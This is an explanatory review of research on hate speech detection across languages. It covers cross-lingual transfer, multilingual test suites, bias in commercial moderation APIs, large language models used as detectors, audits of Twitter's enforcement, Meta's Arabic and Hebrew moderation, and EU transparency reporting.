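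The main cause was swearing. *Porca puttana* literally means something like "pig whore", but Italians use it to express frustration, such as when they drop a plate. The Italian test set had 276 tweets with this phrase, all harmless, and a detector trained on English and Spanish classified every one as misogynous. In one of them, the writer only asks how the hell anyone can break a washing machine. Spanish has a similar problem with *puta*, which is an insult to women but also an exclamation of surprise.

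| Test tweets with such expressions | Zero-shot detector correct | Detector trained on the language correct |
|---|---|---|
| 294 Italian tweets | 9 (3%) | 291 (99%) |
| 627 Spanish tweets | 365 (58%) | 514 (82%) |

The 285 Italian mistakes make up more than a quarter of the 1,000 tweets in the test set. When Nozza removed the expressions from the data, the English-trained detector's score on Italian rose from 0.45 to 0.66, so the expressions explain much, but not all, of the failure. XLM-R, a larger multilingual model, also lost about 20 points when moved from English to Italian or Spanish.

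The tweets were collected by keyword, which is why so many contained these words. The loss would be smaller among ordinary Italian tweets. Because the errors on *porca puttana* are false positives, they silence Italians who swear rather than leaving more misogyny online.

The detector trained on Italian may also rely on a shortcut. An analysis of its decisions showed that it treated *porca puttana* as a sign that a tweet was harmless. Every test tweet with the phrase was harmless, so the test can't show whether the detector would miss a misogynous tweet containing it.

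Pooling the two targets hides the failure. On the combined Spanish test, a detector trained on English and Italian scored 0.63, which looks tolerable. Nozza argues that earlier researchers who judged transfer effective relied on pooled scores like this one.

English training data doesn't always produce a good detector, even for English. The English-trained detector scored only 0.37 on English tweets about immigrants, while the Italian-trained one scored 0.64. The English training tweets were full of hashtags such as #SendThemBack, and the detector relied on them.

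### How far a few local examples go

Adding a few training examples in the target language recovers part of the lost performance. Nozza added 1% of the Italian training tweets about women (25 tweets) to the English and Spanish data. The score on Italian rose from 0.44 to 0.66, closing about 60% of the gap with the detector trained on Italian. For Spanish, adding 29 tweets closed about 40% of the gap.

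In *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022) examined this more systematically in Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi and Arabic. They trained some detectors only on local posts, and others first on 20,000 English posts and then on the local ones. They varied the number of local posts from 10 to 2,000 and repeated each setting with ten random samples, because results from a sample of 20 posts can depend on which posts are drawn. They tested the detectors on other tweets from the same collection and on the sentences of *Multilingual HateCheck*. All figures are macro F1 scores.

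| Training | Tweets, 20 local posts | Tweets, 200 | Tweets, 2,000 | Test sentences, 20 | Test sentences, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish only | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| English, then Spanish | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Italian only | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| English, then Italian | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Hindi only | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
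| English, then Hindi | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

On tweets, most of the benefit comes from the first 200 local posts. Röttger and colleagues fitted a curve in which the score depends on the logarithm of the number of local posts, $N$:

$$F = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln N$$

On this curve, each doubling of $N$ adds the same amount, $\beta_1 \ln 2$. For Spanish, that is 5.5 points for a detector trained only on Spanish and 2.5 points for one trained on English first. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 posts therefore adds as much as going from 100 to 200, but requires labelling ten times as many new posts.

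More local data raised the detectors' scores on tweets but lowered them on test sentences, from 0.57 to 0.33 in Hindi and from 0.60 to 0.31 in Arabic. The detectors were moving towards flagging nothing, which would score 0.23. They may have learned to rarely flag hate because only 12% of the Hindi tweets are hateful.

The choice of English data also mattered. The English posts used for the table were written to fool a detector. With either of two ordinary English collections and 20 Spanish tweets, the score on the Spanish test sentences was at most 0.60 instead of 0.83. The posts may have helped because the test sentences were also written to be difficult, so the advantage could be smaller on a real platform.

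These are averages over all target groups. A sample of 20 Spanish tweets contains about eight hateful ones, too few for a detector to learn much about hatred of any particular group.

### Multilingual HateCheck

*Multilingual HateCheck* covers Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. It has 36,582 sentences, with 25 to 27 functional tests per language. Some tests cover kinds of hate speech, such as threats, slurs and dehumanising language, while others cover harmless sentences that resemble it, such as "I don't hate Black people" or a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it.

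Native speakers who had worked on hate speech wrote the sentences. They started from the English versions but were free to change them, since idioms like "murder that beat" and most swear words have no direct translation. They also chose seven groups for each language, including women in all ten languages and lower-caste people only in Hindi. The German templates needed separate forms for gender, number and case. Three other native speakers then checked every sentence, and they disagreed with the intended labels more often than the English annotators had. The language experts who reviewed these disagreements said most of them arose because the annotators hadn't followed the instructions.

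The researchers used the suite to test a multilingual model they had trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets, so its results for the other seven languages are zero-shot. The last three columns give the share of sentences it labelled correctly.

| Language | In training data | Macro F1 | Positive statements about a group | Criticism that quotes hate speech | Hate speech with a slur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
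| Italian | Yes | 69.6 | 81% | 38% | 52% |
| Portuguese | Yes | 68.5 | 67% | 22% | 77% |
| Mandarin | No | 71.5 | 76% | 44% | 71% |
| German | No | 68.9 | 59% | 32% | 68% |
| Dutch | No | 66.7 | 51% | 48% | 55% |
| Polish | No | 66.2 | 74% | 61% | 51% |
| Arabic | No | 59.4 | 48% | 10% | 77% |
| Hindi | No | 58.1 | 40% | 17% | 64% |

The detector flagged about half of the Dutch sentences that say something positive about a group, and 60% of the Hindi ones. In Polish it made fewer such mistakes but missed almost half of the slurs. It scored 84.7 on ordinary Spanish tweets but recognised only 43% of the Spanish sentences with slurs. The test sentences are in Argentinian Spanish, so some of the slurs may have been rare in its training tweets.

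The overall scores make the detector look better than it is. About 70% of the sentences are hateful, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.82 on the hateful ones. The detector scored higher than that in only three of the ten languages. Its F1 on harmless sentences, which ranged from 0.38 in Hindi to 0.61 in Mandarin, is more informative.

Relatedness to the training languages partly explains why the detector did fairly well on French and badly on Hindi and Arabic, but not why it scored highest on Mandarin. XLM-R, the model on which the detector is built, was pretrained on more Mandarin than Hindi or Arabic, and this may matter more than relatedness. The test suites aren't translations of each other, so a difference of two or three points between languages means little.

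### Singapore's four languages

*SGHateCheck* (Ng, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) is a similar suite for Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English), Malay, Mandarin and Tamil. The researchers drafted many of the sentences with ChatGPT and Google Translate, and native speakers corrected or replaced them. The researchers then trained five models, including mBERT and 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 2 and Mistral, first on English posts alone and then on English, Mandarin and Malay posts together. The table shows averages across the five models.

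| Test language | Hateful sentences caught, English training | Hateful sentences caught, three-language training | Harmless sentences passed, English training | Harmless sentences passed, three-language training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singlish | 28% | 46% | 95% | 84% |
| Malay | 9% | 50% | 99% | 71% |
| Mandarin | 6% | 64% | 100% | 62% |
| Tamil | 1% | 6% | 99% | 97% |

Detectors trained only on English caught almost no hate speech in Tamil and missed most of it even in Singlish. Adding Mandarin and Malay posts to the training data greatly improved detection in those two languages, though with more false alarms, and barely helped in Tamil. Most of these models had an accuracy of about 0.8 on ordinary English test posts, so a developer who ran only the usual test would not have noticed the problem.

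After the three-language training, average F1 also differed by group, at 0.53 for sentences about Muslims and 0.39 for sentences about old people. Hate speech datasets often cover Muslims but rarely cover old people.

### Does bias travel with the detector?

If a detector learns more about some groups than others, transfer could spread that imbalance to every language it serves. *Multilingual HateCheck* gives some evidence of this. French, Italian and Mandarin share the same seven groups, and within each language the sentences are identical apart from the group. These are the detector's macro F1 scores:

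| Group | Italian | French | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | 72.4 | 66.8 | 74.0 |
| Women | 70.1 | 70.9 | 74.5 |
| Muslims | 69.0 | 66.2 | 68.3 |
| Gay people | 68.2 | 56.4 | 70.3 |
| Black people | 67.7 | 61.5 | 66.7 |
| Trans people | 67.6 | 65.4 | 71.0 |
| Disabled people | 64.4 | 61.2 | 72.6 |

Women and immigrants have the two highest scores in all three languages. They are also the two groups covered by HatEval, which supplied the Spanish training tweets, and the Italian training data covered immigrants too. The detector was not trained on any labelled French or Mandarin, so its strength on these groups probably carried over from the training languages. The lowest scores were less predictable. They were for gay people in French, disabled people in Italian and Black people in Mandarin. A developer who checked only the Italian results would not have known that the detector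 did worst on gay people in French.

To measure the effect of transfer directly, researchers have to run the same bias test on models trained with and without the other languages. In *Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages*, Levy, John and colleagues (2023) did this for sentiment analysis, which rates text as positive or negative. They trained mBERT once on a single language and once on English, Spanish, Italian, Chinese and Hebrew together. They then inserted mentions of different groups into parallel sentences, such as "Everyone hates Jewish women", and measured how much the scores varied between groups. Training on all five languages increased the variation in every case except race in English and Italian.

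Some of that effect may come from mixing kinds of text, because the training data was Amazon reviews for three of the languages but came from other sources for Italian and Hebrew. When Levy and colleagues trained only on Amazon reviews in three languages, multilingual training changed the scores less. *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, the study that took its German terms from government bodies, reached a similar conclusion. A hate speech detector might behave differently, since a sentence can be negative without being hateful.

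For hate speech, Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Model and Evaluation*, compared separate and joint training on the five-language corpus by Huang and colleagues, which has estimates of each author's age, gender, race and country. The bias here concerns who wrote a post, while Levy and colleagues looked at whom a sentence mentions. Lin and colleagues also developed a method to reduce it. During training, the method pulls together the representations of posts that have the same label but are in different languages. It does the same for posts with the same label by different kinds of author, so that the detector finds it harder to tell, say, older from younger writers. The total loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

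$$L = \alpha L_{\text{language}} + \beta L_{\text{author}} + (1-\alpha-\beta) L_{\text{label}}$$

where the first two terms are high when such posts lie far apart, and the third is high when the detector gets labels wrong. An automatic search chooses the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

This table shows the gap between older and younger authors in how often the detector wrongly flagged their harmless posts, in percentage points.

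| Language | Trained separately | Trained jointly | Joint training with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9.8 | 5.8 | 9.6 |
| Italian | 2.3 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Spanish | 5.1 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Polish | 5.9 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Portuguese | 22.9 | 17.9 | 11.2 |
| Average | 9.2 | 6.5 | 5.4 |

Joint training reduced the average gap but more than doubled it in Italian. The new method appears to reduce the average further, with a macro F1 of 69.1, compared with 70.0 for separate training and 68.2 for plain joint training. But the improvement comes from Portuguese, which has by far the fewest posts. Without Portuguese, the average gap is 3.6 points for plain joint training and 3.9 for the new method. The researchers trained each model from only one random starting point, so a second run might have ranked the two methods differently.

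Another method in the comparison, SentBias, had the smallest average gap, 3.6 points, but its AUC outside English was between 0.35 and 0.50, no better than guessing. Lin and colleagues call this "false fairness". BERT had the same problem in Huang and colleagues' study.

### Ready-made detectors

Many websites and researchers send their texts to a commercial service instead of training their own detector. The best known is Jigsaw's Perspective API. *Toxic Bias* (2023) compared its scores across languages on Twitter conversations and random summaries of Wikipedia articles. German texts got significantly higher toxicity scores than texts in any other language, whatever their content.

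The Wikipedia summaries are important to this study because encyclopaedia entries are hardly abusive in any language, whereas higher scores for German tweets could mean that Germans are ruder on Twitter. A newspaper group that used the same threshold on all its websites would remove more harmless comments by German readers than by French ones. A separate threshold for each language would reduce the problem, but only if someone had noticed it. The researchers suspected the training data or the model itself but couldn't determine the cause, because Jigsaw doesn't let outsiders inspect the model.

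Perspective's toxicity score also covers rudeness and swearing, so it is a poor measure of hate speech. Perspective also had a narrower score for attacks on identity in German, Italian and Portuguese, three of the languages in *Multilingual HateCheck*. The detector trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets did better than Perspective in all three, including German, which it had not been trained on. Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, had commissioned the work.

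Perspective API will close on 31 December 2026, and customers will get no direct help with moving to a replacement (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats the closure as the loss of a measurement tool for research, since many studies of online abuse and of language models used the API's scores. Once the service is offline, nobody will be able to check whether the German problem still existed when it closed.

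Perspective's competitors have had little public scrutiny outside English. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million English queries to Perspective and the moderation services of OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google Cloud. The services relied on words such as "black" as signs of hatred. They flagged too much harmless text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, as well as reclaimed slurs and replies to hate speech. They also missed too much veiled hatred, especially of LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest. Only two providers gave a date for their model, both in 2023, so the current versions may behave differently. The services could also have other biases in Italian or Danish that an audit in English can't reveal.

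### Large language models as detectors

A large language model can detect hate speech without labelled posts in any language, which removes the usual reason for transfer from English. It may still work better in some languages than in others. Newer versions have since replaced all four large models in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches*: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B.

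*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on more languages. It extended the Singapore suite to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, and kept only sentences on which three native speakers agreed. The twelve models were OpenAI's o3, from 2025, Gemini, DeepSeek and nine smaller open models. The table gives F1 scores for five of them, tested without extra training on hate speech.

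| Model | Singlish | Indonesian | Vietnamese | Tamil | Tagalog | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 83.1 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 86.0 | 82.6 | 80.2 |
| Gemini | 79.9 | 84.6 | 79.8 | 81.1 | 78.5 | 76.5 |
| Gemma | 74.5 | 80.4 | 83.1 | 78.4 | 77.3 | 76.6 |
| DeepSeek | 77.0 | 74.5 | 77.3 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 67.0 |
| Llama 8B | 73.9 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 69.1 |

Two years earlier, the detectors trained on English had caught 1% of the hateful Tamil sentences. The o3 model scored higher on Tamil than on Singlish. This doesn't prove that it understands Tamil better, because the Singlish suite includes deliberately disguised spellings, which make it harder. But o3 doesn't show the steep drop outside English that the smaller Llama model does.

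The comparison may favour o3 and Gemini. Older OpenAI and Google models drafted the Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese sentences before native speakers edited them, and a model may process sentences more easily when a related model wrote them. On a second set of sentences, which another language model wrote in a more colloquial style, o3's score for Tagalog fell from 82.6 to 74.8. Some of that drop probably comes from bad test sentences, because only 61% of the Tagalog sentences that native speakers checked met all the quality criteria.

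Training on labelled posts still helped many of the smaller models. Gemma was trained on posts in the test languages, except that general English posts were used in place of Singlish ones. It then scored 82.3 in Thai, 88.7 in Vietnamese and 86.2 in Singlish, ahead of o3 in all three. Its Mandarin score fell from 77.0 to 65.0, so a developer who checked only the languages that improved could make the service worse for Mandarin speakers. Many models mistook replies that quote or condemn hate speech for hate speech, both before and after this training.

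Most models did better on sentences about religion and ethnicity than on those about gender and sexuality, disability, age or people living with HIV. Even o3 and Gemini had lower scores for age and HIV in some languages. This qualifies the English results of Wang and Song, whose four models treated seven common groups almost equally. Those seven did not include people living with HIV, whom Ng and colleagues included for the Philippines and Vietnam because local experts, guided by each country's law, had named them as a group that needs protection.

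Researchers have tested GPT-5.1, a newer and stronger OpenAI model than o3, on representative samples of tweets. These samples are closer to what a platform's detector processes than any set of test sentences.

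## How detection and moderation differ by language on real platforms

Researchers tested GPT-5.1 on tweets from a single 24-hour period that began on 21 September 2022. A team had downloaded every public tweet from that period, about 375 million, roughly ten minutes after each one appeared. For two later studies, researchers had people label random samples of these tweets. One study measured how well detectors find hate speech among ordinary tweets, and the other measured what Twitter did about hate speech.

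The two studies define hate speech differently. The first counts attacks on political groups, such as a tweet calling the German Greens vermin. The second follows Twitter's rules at the time, which protected groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion and gender. 1.0% of the German tweets were hateful by the first definition and 0.25% by the second, so prevalence figures from one study should not be applied to the other.

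### Detectors on an ordinary day of tweets

*HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sampled 240,000 tweets, with 20,000 in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. Three people labelled every tweet. The researchers ran Perspective API, the most downloaded open-source detectors for each language, and two small language models (Llama 3.1 and Aya 23) on the tweets. For comparison, they ran the same detectors on existing academic datasets and on the short test sentences of HateCheck and its multilingual version.

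Averaged over all detectors and samples, average precision was 87.2% on the test sentences, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. The table shows the detector that did best on the random tweets in each sample.

| Sample | Best detector | Academic datasets | Test sentences | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Perspective API | 40.1 | 96.9 | 37.7 |
| Spanish | Perspective API | 50.9 | 96.0 | 34.1 |
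| German | Open-source | 64.3 | 97.2 | 19.3 |
| Portuguese | Perspective API | 30.9 | 94.6 | 14.5 |
| Indonesian | Perspective API | 65.5 | – | 11.1 |
| Arabic | Perspective API | 18.7 | 89.6 | 10.2 |
| English | Perspective API | 58.9 | 95.1 | 10.1 |
| Turkish | Perspective API | 31.4 | – | 6.5 |
| India | Perspective API | 61.9 | – | 42.9 |
| Nigeria | Open-source | 65.7 | – | 30.9 |
| United States | Perspective API | 58.9 | – | 12.3 |
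| Kenya | Perspective API | 31.6 | – | 9.1 |

Much of the drop occurs because hate speech is rare in the HateDay tweets. About 70% of the test sentences are hateful, compared with an average of 0.7% of the tweets. A random detector would therefore score about 70% on the test sentences and 0.7% on the tweets, so 87.2% is a weaker result than it looks, and 9.4% a stronger one. But hate speech is also rare on real platforms, so 9.4% better reflects how well detection works there.

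Difficult content also makes detection less accurate. The best open-source detector for Indonesian scored 90.2% on academic data and 3.5% on tweets, while Perspective API's score barely fell in French. Tonneau and colleagues examined the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample and found that about a third were offensive but not hateful. In Arabic, English and Portuguese, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones among the highest-scoring tweets. This is because offensive tweets are more common overall. They were 2.5 times as common as hateful ones in French and 19 times as common in Portuguese. Other false positives quoted someone else's hate speech, or were replies that nobody could judge without seeing the original tweet.

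### Is it a European advantage?

The best detector averaged 23.1% in the five European languages and 9.3% in Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. Much of this gap comes from French and Spanish, so it is weak evidence that detectors serve European languages better in general. The other three European languages average 14.6%, and English did no better than Arabic despite having far more labelled data than any other language. Turkish came last, partly because Perspective API didn't officially support it.

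Average precision varies even more across the country samples, at 42.9% on tweets from India and 9.1% on tweets from Kenya, so a single score for "English" is a poor guide to the service that users in either country get. In Nigeria, an open-source detector trained on Nigerian tweets scored 30.9%, compared with 8.6% for Perspective API. This seems to strongly support using local training data, but the Nigerian detector may have had an advantage because the HateDay labelling rules were partly based on the definition used to train it.

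Comparing these scores across samples is also risky because average precision tends to rise with the share of hateful posts. About 1.7% of the Indian tweets were hateful, against 0.4% of the English ones. In both samples, the best detector scored roughly 25 times as high as a random detector would. This ratio is imperfect too, since it can go higher where hate is rarer, but it suggests that scores were higher on the Indian sample in large part because hate was more common there.

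Average precision would also not reflect Perspective API's tendency to score all German text too high, because the metric depends only on how a detector ranks tweets within one sample.

### Covering the right targets

Tonneau and colleagues offer an explanation for the differences: in some languages, researchers have collected hatred against the groups that people actually attack, and in others they haven't. To test this, they made two lists for each language or country. One gives the share of academic datasets that cover each kind of target, and the other gives the share of hateful tweets aimed at it. They compared the lists by cosine similarity,

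$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

which is 1 when the proportions match and 0 when the lists have no targets in common. For example, say that 20% of the hateful tweets in a language concern race, 20% gender and 60% politics. Datasets split 50%, 40% and 10% would have a similarity of 0.56, and datasets split 30%, 20% and 50% a similarity of 0.98.

Across the twelve samples, the best detector's score had a correlation of 0.76 with this similarity and −0.47 with the number of labelled posts. The second correlation is not statistically significant. With so few samples, both figures are imprecise. The first could plausibly lie between about 0.3 and 0.9, and the second between about −0.8 and 0.1. Even so, the data fit poorly with the idea that more labelled posts of any kind are enough to make a detector work better in a language.

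Political hatred accounts for much of the mismatch. It made up as much as 66% of the hatred in German, but few datasets cover it. In ten of the twelve samples, it was over-represented among the tweets that the best detector missed. Hatred based on religion was under-represented among the missed tweets, also in ten samples. This fits the surveys of dataset targets, in which religion is among the most common targets and political affiliation is less common.

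This explanation has a gap, because Jigsaw did not train Perspective API, the best detector in ten of the twelve samples, just on the datasets that the researchers counted. The researchers also used its "identity attack" score, which may not be meant to cover insults to Greens or Republicans. Political hatred may be harder to detect, or may differ from what the detector measures, so languages with a lot of it may get low scores whatever their datasets contain. Retraining one detector with and without political examples would help settle the question.

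The samples also contain few hateful tweets. The one from Kenya has just 31 among 20,000. If a detector caught 15 of them, its true recall could be anything from about 32% to 65%. As with the Danish and Nigerian test sets, there are too few hateful tweets to compare target groups. The study is therefore much better evidence that detectors do badly on real tweets than evidence for a precise ranking of languages.

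The labels also don't represent the views of everyone who uses a language. The three annotators for Spanish were all from Mexico, the three for Arabic were all men under 30, and nobody from Portugal labelled the Portuguese tweets.

### What Twitter removed

A detector is only one part of a moderation system, which also includes user reports, human reviewers and private data about accounts. The second study, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), looked at the outcome of the whole system. The researchers had annotators label 540,000 tweets from the same day, then checked five months later which were still there. For each of the eight languages and four countries, they used 30,000 random tweets and another 15,000 sampled with more weight on those with more likes and replies.

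About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. The other 20% is an upper limit on what Twitter took down, because its records don't distinguish tweets the company deleted from those users deleted. Of that 20%, 8.6 percentage points were tweets from accounts that Twitter had suspended. Depending on what the researchers controlled for, a hateful tweet was between 0.2 and 2.8 percentage points more likely to disappear than a comparable harmless one. The difference was 29 points for scams and 17 for adult content. Calls for violence were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets.

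By language, the results for the random samples were:

| Language | Hateful tweets found | Gone after five months | Hateful tweets' authors suspended | Other users suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 76 | 22% | 12% | 27% |
| English | 58 | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| French | 181 | 20% | 9% | 4% |
| German | 74 | 16% | 8% | 5% |
| Indonesian | 37 | 24% | 17% | 5% |
| Portuguese | 32 | 9% | 3% | 3% |
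| Spanish | 97 | 18% | 6% | 2% |
| Turkish | 151 | 23% | 5% | 10% |

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that removal was unrelated to language, but their evidence supports only a weaker claim. They tested whether being hateful raised a tweet's chance of removal more in some languages than in others, and found no significant difference (p = 0.15). With 32 to 181 hateful tweets per language, however, the test could reliably detect only differences of at least 18 to 26 percentage points. If Twitter had removed 30% of hateful tweets in English and 15% in Spanish, the study would probably have missed the difference. A difference between languages did appear in a version of the test that accounted for scams and adult content, run on a third of the tweets (p = 0.03), and in the test for suspended accounts, although no single language stood out clearly in either.

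The last two columns show why a raw comparison of languages would be misleading. Twitter suspended 27% of the Arabic-language users who had posted nothing hateful in the sample, but only 12% of those who had posted something hateful. Many of the suspended accounts were probably spam. An Arabic tweet was therefore more likely than a Spanish one to disappear for reasons unrelated to hate speech.

At the time, Germany's Network Enforcement Act required large platforms to remove illegal content such as hate speech or face fines of up to €50 million. Yet the removal rate for German was no higher than for other languages. The authors suggest this was because the authorities had fined companies only for faults in their reporting and procedures.

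Elon Musk bought Twitter about a month after the tweets appeared, so the five months cover both the old and new management. The audit attributes most of what it found to the old management, because Twitter had not promptly removed even the clearest calls for violence. It has no data on X today.

### GPT-5.1 and the problem of rare hate

Tonneau and colleagues' audit also tested GPT-5.1 by giving it a definition of hate speech and asking for a 1 or a 0 for each tweet. The model caught a large share of the hateful tweets, but its precision was very low, meaning that most of the tweets it flagged were not hateful. The audit plots these results by language without giving exact figures, but it does give figures for the detectors that return a score. Their best average precision ranged from 31% in French to 2% in Turkish, with 28% in Spanish and 8% in Arabic and Indonesian.

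GPT-5.1 could understand tweets well and still have low precision, because hateful tweets are rare. On average, 0.29% of tweets were hateful by the audit's definition. A model that caught 95% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would do very well on a functional test, yet only one in 19 of its flags would be right. For half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than about 0.3% of harmless tweets. It is doubtful that one person could meet that standard, since three trained annotators using the same written rules agreed only moderately on these tweets (a kappa of 0.50).

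The prompt may also have lowered the model's precision. It listed age, disability, caste and serious disease among the protected characteristics and counted "subtle or implicit negativity", while the annotators followed Twitter's policy. Some of GPT-5.1's errors may therefore be correct under the prompt's definition. A newer model or a prompt that matches the annotators' policy could do better.

The audit also partly tests the HateDay explanation about political hatred. Its definition of hate speech excludes hatred of political groups, yet the best English detector still scored only 11%, so missing political data can't be the whole reason for the low English score. However, hateful tweets were also rarer under this definition, which lowers average precision. On the Nigerian tweets, Perspective API scored highest, at 5%, so the local detector that had reached 30.9% in HateDay must have scored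 5% or less. The cause of this fall is unclear because the definition and the sample had both changed, and the lead author had rechecked the tweets labelled as hateful.

### Moderators by language

Detectors that flag badly may still rank well. Half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that the best detector scored highest, so people could find many of them by starting from the top of the list. How far down they get depends on how many people there are. In the audit's simulation, the share of a language's tweets that moderators can check in a day is

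$$p = \frac{M \times r \times h}{k \times V}$$

where $M$ is the number of moderators, $r$ the tweets each one reviews per hour (100), $h$ the hours in a shift (8), $k$ the number of people who must look at each tweet (3) and $V$ the day's tweets. One moderator accounts for 267 tweets a day. According to HateDay, a tenth of a day's English tweets comes to 5.1 million, which would keep about 19,000 moderators busy.

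Checking popular tweets first would help. Two thirds of the hateful tweets got no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, and 11% of them got 80% of all the engagement. The simulation therefore multiplies a detector's score by the logarithm of a tweet's early engagement (plus one) and sends the tweets with the highest results to moderators.

Tonneau and colleagues took the number of moderators from a report that X filed with the EU in 2023, and assumed that 31% of moderation work concerned hate speech. They estimated that these moderators would have prevented an average of 24.5% of the engagement with hateful tweets in the six languages for which X gave numbers. Nearly all of the prevented engagement was in English, French and German, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese were effectively unmoderated. German-language moderators would have seen about a quarter of the hateful tweets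 in their language, and Spanish-language moderators about 1%.

These results come from a model, and the staffing figures are its weakest part. X filed the report a year after the tweets appeared and after large layoffs. If the report left out people who work only on Latin America or the Middle East, it would understate the staffing for Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. The simulation also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. However, it has three people read every tweet, which is more thorough than platforms usually are. With one reviewer per tweet, the same staff could review three times as many tweets.

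The audit's main conclusion is that hate stays online because of how companies spend money, not because of technical limits. Preventing 80% of the engagement with hateful tweets would have cost about $21 million a year for German, less than half the maximum German fine, and 1.3% of Twitter's revenue for English. The argument is convincing for those two languages. For all eight languages, however, the cost rises to 7.9% of revenue, and Arabic and Turkish, where detectors do worst, account for much of the increase. In the simulation, preventing most of the engagement took roughly 1,000 moderators for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic, partly because there are more Arabic tweets and partly because the detector ranks fewer of the hateful ones near the top. A company with the same number of moderators per tweet in every language would still protect Arabic speakers less. Equal protection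 would require either more money per tweet for Arabic or a better Arabic detector.

### Arabic and Hebrew at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has faced the opposite complaint about Arabic, that it removes too much. During the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, many Palestinians reported that the company had taken down harmless posts. Meta hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to investigate, and BSR published its findings in September 2022.

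BSR concluded that Meta had removed too much in Arabic, relative to the number of users, and too little in Hebrew. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. BSR also thought the Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, and that some posts had gone to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. It found unintentional bias, because the consequences fell mainly on Palestinians and Arabic speakers, but no sign that Meta had intended to discriminate.

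Having a classifier for only one language is enough to cause more wrongful removals in that language and more unremoved hate speech in the other. If Arabic and Hebrew each have 100,000 posts, 1,000 of them hateful, an Arabic classifier that catches 60% of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others removes 600 hateful posts and 990 harmless ones. With no Hebrew classifier, all the Hebrew posts, hateful or harmless, stay up until somebody reports them. Arabic speakers therefore lose more legitimate posts, while the people attacked in Hebrew posts, who may also be Arabic speakers, get less protection.

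Meta said it had launched a Hebrew classifier. In October 2023, after the Hamas attack on Israel and the start of the war in Gaza, the Wall Street Journal reported from internal documents that Meta was not using the classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data for the system to work properly. The newspaper also reported that Meta, which normally hid comments rated at least 80% likely to be hostile speech, had lowered that threshold to 40% for much of the Middle East and then to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories. Meta could therefore hide a comment from the Palestinian territories but leave an identical comment with the same score visible elsewhere. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, three out of four comments that score exactly 25% are not hostile.

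The company defended the change as a temporary response to a surge in hateful comments. A surge can justify a lower threshold, but the company applied this threshold according to where comments came from, so everyone in the Palestinian territories faced stricter moderation, including people who had posted nothing hostile.

In December 2023 Human Rights Watch published a review of 1,050 cases in which Facebook or Instagram had removed or suppressed posts about the war in Gaza, and judged that 1,049 were peaceful posts in support of Palestinians. The organisation had asked the public to send in cases, so the count is evidence of hundreds of wrongful removals, but it can't be used to compare the error rates for Arabic and Hebrew. That comparison would require labelling random samples in both languages, including posts that Meta had removed, and only Meta has the removed posts.

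### What European law makes platforms disclose

Article 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the Union to report indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, "broken down by each official language of the Member States". They must also report how many moderators they have for each language. Since July 2025, all platforms have had to use the same reporting templates, which require figures for accuracy, precision and recall.

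In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked eight large platforms' first reports in the new format, which cover the second half of 2025. They found that only four platforms gave accuracy figures by language.

| Platform | Breakdown | Precision, overall | Recall, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 24 languages | 96% | 52% |
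| Instagram | 24 languages | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages | 98% | 87% |
| X | 7 languages | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| TikTok | By country | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Snapchat | By country | 94% | 95% |
| YouTube (users' posts) | By country | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| Pinterest | None | 96% | 93% |

The paper is inconsistent about LinkedIn, as it later lists the platform's figures as broken down by country. A breakdown by country can't replace one by language, because Belgium's figures would mix Dutch with French and German, and a Turkish speaker in Berlin would count towards Germany's. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of its content.

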